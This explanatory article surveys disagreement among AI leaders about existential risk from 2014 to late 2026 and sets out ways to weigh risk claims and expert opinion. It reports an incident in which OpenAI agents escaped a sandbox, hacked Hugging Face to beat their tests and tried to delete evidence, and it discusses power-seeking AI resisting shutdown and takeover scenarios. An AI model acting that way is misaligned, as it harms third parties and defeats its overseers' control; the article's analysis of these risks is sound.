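# Disagreement among AI leaders about danger, and how to assess expert opinion on AI risk

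## The public dispute, from 2014 to November 2026

Leading figures in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree in public about how dangerous the technology is and about what governments should do. Some think that advanced AI could kill everyone or take control of the future away from people, and they want laws, or an agreement between companies, to slow its development. Others regard that prospect as science fiction, or as a distraction from damage that AI already does. The dispute is more than ten years old, and several of the people in it have changed position, some more than once. In the second half of 2026 it moved into the centre of American politics, after AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems. (An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.)

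Most outsiders cannot check the technical arguments themselves. Instead, they hear flat contradictions between AI leaders, people whose statements carry weight because of their scientific standing, executive position or both.

### The terms

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia supplies the chips that run most of their models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is one of the most outspoken participants in the dispute.

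Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means one that outdoes them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defines superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, which adds that there is no agreed technical threshold for it. Much of the worry concerns one route to superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to design and train a more capable successor, which then does the same.

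An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's own probability that AI causes one, and they often give the number without a date or conditions. People with a low p(doom) sometimes still warn about the risk publicly. In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, Shapira asked Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, about the risk. Vardi thinks it "very unlikely" that people would let the technology run that far out of control, but he signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

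### From Musk and Hawking to July 2017

Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began warning about AI in 2014. That August he wrote on Twitter that it might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and that some national or international oversight might be wise. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that a full artificial intelligence could redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in a 2015 essay that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as TimesLIVE recalled in September 2026. Later in 2015 Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI. According to The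 Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, its backers acted partly because they feared the technology would end up with Google, which they did not trust with it.

Andrew Ng gave the best-known reply in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng had co-founded Google's deep-learning project and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. His comparison implies that it is too early to do useful work on the problem, just as nobody can do useful work on crowding on Mars when no one has landed there yet.

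On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a rare case in which government had to regulate early, because by the time it reacted to a disaster it would be too late. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, responded a few days later in an interview with the technology site TechCrunch. He argued that a regulation applies to nothing unless it changes something that somebody does, and he asked which behaviour Musk wanted to change, since no existing system could do what Musk feared. He added that self-driving Teslas would be a real subject for rules. He also pointed out that Hawking and other prominent people warning about AI did not work in the field.

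Musk had partly answered this objection when he spoke to the governors. He wanted a public agency that would first find out what developers were doing and only then write rules. An agency can collect information before anyone knows what to forbid, but the proposal leaves open what the rules would be. Brooks could be right to object even if Musk was right about the danger, because a threat may be real for years before anyone can draft a sensible law against it.

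Zuckerberg objected to the effect of the warnings. In a live Facebook broadcast on 23 July, he said that people who drum up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible", and pointed to the lives that better diagnosis and safer cars would save. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg had a limited understanding of the subject.

### 2023: the scientists divide

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months two of the field's most honoured scientists had joined those warning about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's systems. In 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers, and Bengio signed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in the most advanced work. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the fears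 overblown. Brooks could no longer say that the people giving warnings did not work in AI, but LeCun's disagreement meant that expertise did not settle the matter either. According to SBS's *인공지능 전쟁에 참전한 세력들 모두가 추구하는 그것*, a Korean essay on that year's camps, Brooks kept to a more durable argument, that an existential threat would not arrive suddenly and people would see it coming with time to change course. Also in 2023, Altman told the US Senate that he favoured regulation of powerful models.

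### The split of September to November 2026

An incident in July 2026 revived the dispute. OpenAI had given its agents a security exercise in which they had to find a hidden code. According to CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, the agents secretly set up a message board, got out onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, for information to help them beat their tests. Some then tried to delete the evidence. On 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly with a warning about extinction.

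Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that progress had become "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among the leading developers, and international cooperation that would include authoritarian governments. Boston 25 News reported that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. The essay offered an answer to Brooks's 2017 question about what behaviour should change. Amodei wanted to change how fast particular companies trained particular models, and how secretly they did it.

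Altman agreed the same weekend, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. He said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but he preferred to have competitors do the checking. He had said that summer that government officials without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to judge a new model, while competitors with a week or two to examine it would find the faults and had every incentive to do so.

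Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind who had just become chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, approved of the direction but said the details needed work. He had proposed a standards body, probably funded by industry, modelled on the one through which American brokers regulate themselves. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving it to "a handful of entities"; he wanted universities and other countries involved. His colleague Mustafa Suleyman worried instead about Anthropic training its model Claude on ideas about consciousness and its own welfare. He thought a system that believes it has rights may be impossible to control.

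Zuckerberg and Huang rejected coordination. Zuckerberg wrote that every developer already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces heavy liability if it fails. Huang made a similar argument based on market forces and existing law. He said a company should hold a product back until it is confident in it, and courts can apply current liability rules for damage and cybersecurity. This argument depends on someone being able to sue after the harm, so it is weakest against the catastrophe that Amodei and Hinton have in mind. Huang denies that such a catastrophe is coming. He told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world. Fortune's summary of his remarks omitted the year, which made the claim much broader. Hong (2026) reported in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* that Huang also called leaders who frighten the public "irresponsible",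 the word Zuckerberg had used nine years before.

LeCun, who has left Meta to found a company called AMI Labs, went furthest among the scientists. He told Forlini (2026), in the Fortune interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" that AI would wipe out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase refers to the recent incidents with rogue agents. He called those incidents "totally preventable", saying the agents had done what OpenAI asked, inside sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". He gave two more reasons in Seoul on 12 October, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software, and that AI develops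 gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear overnight.

LeCun and Amodei largely agree about what happened at Hugging Face but disagree about what it means for future models. In LeCun's view, the trouble was careless engineering, so better engineers will fix it, and a more capable model in a well-built sandbox is not alarming. Amodei fears that capability grows faster than anyone's ability to build such a sandbox. One incident cannot settle the disagreement, because both views predict it. A run of escapes from carefully designed environments would count against LeCun's view, and several years of stronger models without such escapes would count against Amodei's.

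Ng's view had not changed since 2015. He told CBS that he saw no "plausible path" to extinction, because the scenarios assume that small errors grow into catastrophes while nobody tries to fix them for a decade. He added that AI would help defend against threats such as an asteroid, so faster progress would lower the risk of extinction. Hinton, by contrast, told the same programme that nobody understands these systems well enough to know what will happen, so people should work hard now on what to do if a bad scenario arrives.

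Another group rejects the terms of this debate. Its best-known member is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI until a dispute over a paper on the problems of language models. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) calls this group the AI ethics camp. Its members point to biased hiring and face-recognition systems, the exploitation of workers, mass surveillance and the environmental damage done by data centres. Some of them hold that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence draws attention away from these harms and from the companies responsible for them. The Los Angeles Times commentary *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) took up this complaint in September. It cited Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who had examined extinction by nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering with colleagues. They found that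 each would require human action and that an actor would face severe constraints, but they also wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out", which is a weaker conclusion than the commentary's headline. The complaint about distraction could hold even if the extinction risk were substantial, because it concerns attention rather than probability.

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "Superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him at length. He argued that models no longer lack intelligence but still lack specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He found it hard to imagine that people could keep control over unrestrained self-improvement, or over a system a thousand times more capable than they are, and he called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable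 "lazy" thinking.

Wang had been most struck by an announcement from a mathematician at Anthropic, who believed that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* reports that Wang attributed the proof to an "alien mind that we don't understand", and that Musk announced on the same day that "unequivocal" superintelligence was already here. Nobody had verified the proof. Outlook India reported only that Claude had improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, and that the hypothesis remained unsolved. Wang's warning also rested on progress in coding and hacking, but he led with the proof, which was his least certain evidence.

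Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with the post's main point but said that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to intervene. Wang answered such criticism by pointing to Meta's months-long delay of its model Muse and to Zuckerberg's call for developers to use most of their computing power for customers rather than self-improvement.

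By then the leaders who favoured pacing were also arguing over how much authority AI should eventually have. Altman said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". On 25 November, Amodei denied that he wanted humans to surrender their free will to machines. He had said in February, according to The Standard's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, that people would want to turn matters over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

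On 30 November Amodei and Altman published proposals, hours apart. Amodei asked Congress for a law. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* lists its main parts as compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators, a government power to halt any model too strong to contain, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use its latest model to train the next. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called instead for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To measure capability they suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the central difference is that the rules would be set by law in Amodei's scheme and by agreement between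 developers in OpenAI's. It also notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit lies or who would verify it. OpenAI had itself asked for mandatory national safety requirements in September, so the two proposals differ more than the two sides' overall positions do.

### Who changed, and on what

Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a reprint of a New York Times map of the camps, lists Altman and Musk under the heading "Shifted". Zuckerberg has also moved, though less far. In July 2025 he announced that superintelligence was "now in sight" and promised to be "rigorous" about new safety risks. Jackson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'*, observed that the safety promise was a brief remark in a long letter.

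| Leader | Earlier positions | On danger, autumn 2026 | On rules, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2015: probably the greatest threat to humanity. 2023: regulate powerful models. Mid-2025: change will be gradual and manageable | Systems far beyond human understanding may escape control | Slow the pace; set limits that all developers share |
| Musk | 2014–2017: regulate early. 2023: backed the pause letter, founded xAI. 2025: briefly joined a deregulating administration | Odds of AI "going bad" roughly 10 to 20 percent | Coordinated slowdown; rivals test each other's models |
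| Hinton | Until 2023: built the technology at Google. From 2023: warns in public | 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity | Congress has perhaps a year to act |
| Zuckerberg | 2017: doomsday talk is irresponsible. 2025: brief promise of rigour on safety | Accepts that there are risks; fears concentrated power most | Each company acts alone, under existing liability |
| Wang | Before November 2026: co-wrote a paper that likened superintelligence to the nuclear bomb | People could lose control of self-improving AI | The whole industry must leave its "default path"; names no law |
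| LeCun | Has dismissed existential risk for years | Not worried "at all" | Opposes pacing |

In the last two columns, people's proposals do not follow from how alarmed they are. Wang is as alarmed as Amodei and proposes far less. Musk wanted early regulation in 2017 and then spent heavily to elect a president who rejects it. Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, dismisses much of the doomsday talk and still wants Congress to pass AI safety standards by the end of the year. Gebru's camp gives little weight to the risk of extinction and wants companies to answer for harms now.

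A view on regulation also rests on judgements about institutions. De Agostini (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun fears extinction less than regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. Someone who shared that fear could think AI fairly dangerous and still oppose a licensing law. Zuckerberg also worries that China would take the lead if rules slowed American releases. Someone who thinks extinction fanciful may still want strict laws because of surveillance or lost jobs. A listener can therefore infer rather little about a leader's p(doom) from their opposition to regulation, or about the laws they would support from their alarm.

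## What a statement about AI danger asserts

A complete claim about AI danger has five parts: the outcome the speaker has in mind, the period in which it might happen, the conditions it depends on, its probability, and the policy the speaker bases on it. Speakers usually leave out at least one of these, and reporters often omit another. Two claims contradict each other only if they concern the same outcome, in the same period and under the same conditions. Many claims that headlines present as conflicting differ in at least one of these three respects.

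Even one person's warnings can differ in most of these parts. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI would wipe out humanity in the next ten years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In October the Chinese news site ifeng reported that he had given the Guardian a figure of 10% to 20% over the coming decades. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* applied the same range to "catastrophic harm", which could include a disaster that people recover from. In November, according to 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), he said that a "Chernobyl" might come that year or the next, meaning a worldwide blackout or a hack that stops global payments for a week. He thought people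 would recover from it and that it might bring world leaders to their senses.

| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Condition | Probability | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, September | AI kills all humans | A decade | None stated | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Be cautious |
| Hinton, October | Human extinction | Coming decades | None stated | 10–20% | Treat the risk as serious |
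| Hinton, November | Blackout or payments collapse | By the end of 2027 | None stated | "May" happen | Leaders should wake up |
| Huang, September | End of the world | By 2030 | None stated | 0% | Keep developing fast |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | None stated | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Near certainty, no percentage | Limit computing power, by force if need be |

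Hinton's first two figures are barely compatible. A steady risk of 10% per decade comes to 19% over two decades and 27% over three, so his October range fits a steady risk only if "decades" means about two.

His figures are also compatible with Huang's. Someone could believe that there is no chance of the world ending by 2030 and a 15% chance of extinction by 2060. Huang does reject Hinton's number. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang was objecting to how Hinton got the number, and he didn't give his own estimate for the next thirty years. Hinton concedes much of this objection. He told NDTV that the figure was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, and told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely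 serious might really happen.

The last row of the table comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional claim, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a reader gives a 95% chance of extinction if someone builds it and a 10% chance that anyone does. Their p(doom) from this source is 9.5%, about the same as Hinton's, even though they agree with Yudkowsky about what would happen if someone built it.

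"Doom" covers several outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery. Its definition of existential catastrophe also includes a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Someone who counts a comfortable life under machine rule as doom will report a higher probability than someone who counts only deaths.

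### Disagreements about words, facts and values

A verbal disagreement disappears when people stop using the disputed word. At Google's developer conference in 2026, Hassabis said that AGI was possible within five years. The Decoder (2026) set this beside LeCun's view that current AI isn't intelligent at all. The two views seem contradictory because LeCun was using a demanding definition, a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, on which intelligence is what you do when you don't know what to do. He also rejects the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialised, as he explained in a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. But he has said that machines could reach human level in five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, which is close to Hassabis's date. They still disagree about which kind of system will get there, which is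 a question of fact.

How much of the whole dispute is verbal? Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by RAND, think that definitions explain some of it. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

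Huang and the AI builders Coxon describes disagree about a fact. In his resignation post, which IBTimes Australia quotes, Coxon wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Huang says the chance by 2030 is zero. Both claims concern the same outcome and date, so they cannot both be right. If the world is intact in 2031, that will match Huang's prediction but won't show he was right, because someone who gave extinction a 5% chance would also have expected it. The word "could" doesn't specify a probability, and is as compatible with 1% as with 60%.

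People can agree completely on a forecast and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Hinton says that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. LeCun, in an interview while still at Meta (TIME's *Yann LeCun*), compared AI with the printing press, which also helped people with bad intentions. He said the benefits were so overwhelming that "you might want to live with those risks". The two remarks aren't fully comparable, because LeCun was talking about disinformation, cyberattacks and pathogens. He added that people who believe the risk is existential have no trade-off to make, so he and Hinton may disagree about extinction mostly on the facts.

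Disagreement about whose interests count is harder to reduce to disagreement about facts. Asked about moral consideration for AI, Hinton said he was willing to be a little selfish and choose humans. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who is also worried about losing control of AI, does not think humans have a deep right to power over the systems they build. He thinks sharing power with AI may turn out to be the right path, provided people choose it knowingly.

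### Breaking a risk into a chain

Once a disagreement is about facts, it helps to know which facts. Carlsmith provided the best-known method for finding out. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and put a probability on each. Every probability is conditional, which means that it is the chance of that premise being true if all the earlier ones are. The chance that all six are true is then the product:

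P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, yet look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
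| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The reason to expect power-seeking is that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system with a badly chosen objective could resist being switched off just because it predicts that it will achieve less once it is off, even if it doesn't hate anyone.

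The chain of premises shows where there is room for hope. Carlsmith gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of failing, partly because he expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would prompt people to act. Hinton's Chernobyl would be one. Carlsmith put the cost of the real Chernobyl at about $770 billion, not far below his threshold. The sixth premise is largely a judgement about values, since someone who expected the machines to create a wonderful future could reject it and still accept the other five.

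Carlsmith's result also depends on what the reader assumes. Someone who is already sure that such systems will be feasible, and shares his other numbers, should replace the first 65% with 100%, which raises the result from about 5% to about 8%.

A chain is most useful for comparing two people. Take an invented example with four factors:

- people build AI far more capable than themselves (0.8)
- some of these systems have goals that nobody intended (0.5)
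- those systems try to gain power (0.5)
- people fail to stop them (0.4 for one person, 0.004 for the other)

The first person gets 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%. The second gets 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.0008, or 0.08%. The public would probably see the first as an alarmist and the second as a sceptic, although they agree on three of the four questions. Both think there is a 20% chance that powerful AI systems will try to take power from people, which would surprise most listeners if they heard it from a sceptic.

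The fourth factor is their crux, the sub-question whose answer would change their view of the main one. Arguing about the others is mostly a waste of time, because if the first person became certain that highly capable AI was coming, their total would rise only from 8% to 10%. It would be more useful to ask the second person why they are 99.6% confident that people would stop such a system. Later experiments brought forecasters together to look for such cruxes.

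### What can go wrong with a chain

Carlsmith lists several objections himself, including that his chain of premises covers only one route to catastrophe. Even if nobody had a strong incentive to build power-seeking systems, a scientist might build one out of curiosity, for instance. The second premise would then be false, and the catastrophe would happen anyway. The product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound even for the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for the missing cases. It also leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to build biological weapons, so his 5% is not a total p(doom).

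Another problem is that long chains of steps tend to produce small probabilities. People are reluctant to call anything 99% likely, so each extra step shrinks the product whether or not it adds a real obstacle. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. The number of steps is also partly up to the author. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its own claims onto Carlsmith's, lists as a separate precondition that some systems know that they are AI and whether they are still in training.

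It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, then developers ignored the warning shots or could not act on them. That should make a person more pessimistic about the next step than they are today, and someone who forgets this will multiply probabilities that are too low.

Carlsmith answers that a short argument can leave steps unstated, just as a long one can add too many. He rewrote his own argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5% overall. The agreement is weak evidence, because he deliberately made the versions consistent and doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias.

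It is more worrying that the result is unstable. His total ranged from about 1% with low guesses for each premise to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 it was above 10%. He also noted that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for being worried about AI, and that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. A chain of premises like this is much more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating how large the danger is.

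### LeCun and Hinton, premise by premise

LeCun's objection often begins with the first premise. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). At Davos in January, he had pointed to AI's limits in the physical world, saying that it can pass the bar exam and write code, yet there are no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars (Fortune, 2026). Hinton has a higher opinion of LLMs, and LeCun told TIME that this was partly why their views had diverged.

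It can't be the whole reason. Carlsmith's first premise doesn't mention LLMs, and any architecture could make it true. LeCun is trying to build a better one, which would learn an internal model of the world and use it to predict what will happen. If human-level AI arrives in five to ten years by that route, LeCun will have helped to bring it about. He might still say that superintelligence is much further off. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that when asked at a summit in India whether it would arrive in the near term, he replied "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime. But a later arrival would only postpone the problem, so his calm about the long run has to come from doubting the later premises.

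Hinton and LeCun disagree outright about whether such a system would want power. Fortune reported that Hinton expects a superintelligence to have a strong desire to survive and to gain control. LeCun told TIME that intelligence and the wish to dominate are unrelated. He argued that evolution gave that wish to social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are clever without it. This is a good reply to anyone who infers machine ambition from human ambition. It doesn't address Carlsmith's argument, in which the system wants power only as a means to something else, such as keeping humans from interrupting its work.

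Hinton and LeCun are closer on whether people could control AI than their reputations suggest. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported Hinton's proposal that developers give AI "maternal instincts". LeCun answered on LinkedIn that this was "a simplified version" of his own long-standing idea, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*. He wants to hard-wire AI so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within guardrails. He considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and would add many simple lower-level rules, such as not running people over.

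Hinton told CNN that forcing AI to submit was misguided, according to illuminem. He says the only working model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. According to Srugim, an Israeli news site, he also said that if AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond chickens, we could not stop it from getting rid of us, so the question would be how to make sure it never wanted to.

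They also disagree about how many attempts people will get to make AI safe. LeCun compares AI to the jet airliner, which engineers made safe over decades of careful work. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during that process. Hinton thinks the comparison fails because there is no second chance if AI takes over. LeCun replies that progress will be gradual, so the early failures will be small. He told TIME that engineers had not even begun to solve the safety problem because nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system, which he finds reassuring but Hinton would presumably find alarming.

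So the dispute lies in both places, and LeCun's position on control depends partly on his position on architecture. In the talk that Language Log quotes, he called for systems that are safe by design and said that LLMs are instead made safe by fine-tuning, which is extra training after the main training. According to 박, he said in Seoul that fine-tuning can keep LLMs from giving dangerous answers, but that is a much weaker guarantee than he wants for his own systems. If he is wrong and LLMs do lead to superintelligence, that AI will lack the hard-wired guardrails his confidence depends on. An interviewer could ask him how worried he would be in that case.

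### What two opposing camps agreed on

In April 2025, two widely read essays described opposite futures. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, described AI automating its own research and transforming the world within about a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expected slow change like that brought by electricity and the internet. That July, some of the authors spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed eleven points of agreement.

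The joint piece defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world will not be normal at all if people build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

They therefore disagree mostly about whether strong AGI will come soon. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each two to four years later than that author's April estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years.

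The forecasts overlap for the years before 2029. Both sides thought that AI would soon match experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), but that it might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous. They also agreed on several policies: no autonomous AI control of critical systems, compulsory transparency about safety measures, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They disagreed about what to rely on if strong AGI arrives. *AI 2027* treats alignment as essential in that case, on the grounds that other controls will fail against superhuman systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those controls.

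The agreement predates the events of 2026. One shared assumption was that AI would remain mostly a tool, unable to act on its own for long, until strong AGI arrived. What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face fits poorly with that assumption, and the authors might not all sign the same text today.

The two camps made nearly the same predictions for the next few years, so those predictions cannot show which camp is right about the longer term. The authors said they were working on measures that could. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, which they expect to run into limits outside the laboratory, such as a shortage of real-world data.

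## Who counts as an expert on AI danger

Carlsmith's premises about AI danger range from what engineers can build, through what companies have reason to want, to what people do after a disaster. Hardly anyone works on all of that, so it is doubtful that there is a field whose members know how dangerous AI is. Brooks assumed there was one when he objected in 2017 that Hawking and other prominent people warning about AI did not work in AI. LeCun knows far more than most people about how neural networks learn, but that doesn't mean he knows whether governments would react in time.

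### What an expert is

Philosophers who write about expertise often start from Alvin Goldman's definition in *Experts* (2001). Goldman defines an expert on a subject as someone who has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Someone slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public would pass that test, so he adds that an expert must also know a substantial body of truths and have the skills to work out true answers to new questions. Reputation plays no part in the definition, so a person can be famous as an expert without being one.

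Goldman also separates a subject's primary questions from its secondary ones. Whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe is a primary question, while what evidence there is and what prominent researchers make of it are secondary. An expert in Goldman's strong sense knows a great deal about both kinds of question, while an expert in his weak sense may know only about the secondary ones. Hinton and LeCun give opposite answers about whether a superintelligence would want power, so they can't both be experts on that question in the strong sense, though they can both be experts in the weak sense.

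There may also be no strong experts on AI danger yet. Grundmann's *Experts* gives the example of Franz Gall, who claimed to read people's personalities from the shape of their skulls. Gall was never an expert on personality, even by the standards of his own day, because skulls don't reveal it. If present evidence doesn't reveal what a superhuman AI would do, years of study won't make anyone an expert on that either.

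Grundmann thinks Goldman's definition counts some people as experts who aren't. He imagines Max, who can't do advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who instantly answers whatever he asks. Max ends up with many true beliefs about mathematics but is still not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore defines experts by the evidence they have and their skill in reasoning from it. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2019) uses a similar definition and counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. This definition is more useful for AI danger because a listener can't look up which of Hinton's beliefs about superintelligence are true, but can ask what evidence he has and what it is evidence about.

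### The layperson's problem

Goldman's novice/two-expert problem concerns a layperson who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinions on the subject that he would trust to settle the matter. Goldman asks whether this person can be justified in believing one expert more than the other while remaining a layperson. He compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on intellectual experts and lists five sources of evidence.

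The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that none of the five can do what Goldman wants, because using each of them well already takes expertise.

| Goldman's source | What it could show about AI danger | Levy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether one side answers the other's points or leaves them standing | A practised debater can seem to answer everything |
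| Agreement from other experts | Whether Hinton or LeCun is the outlier among people who know the subject | Agreement adds weight only if the experts are independent enough, which outsiders can't judge |
| Appraisal by third parties, including credentials | Whether people who know the subject rate the speaker's work highly | Both sides have excellent credentials, and someone has to choose which appraisers to trust |
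| Interests and biases | Whether the speaker gains money or status if people believe the claim | Each side accuses the other, and weighing the accusations takes inside knowledge |
| Track record | Whether the speaker's earlier predictions about AI came true | The two sides dispute which predictions succeeded and which are relevant |

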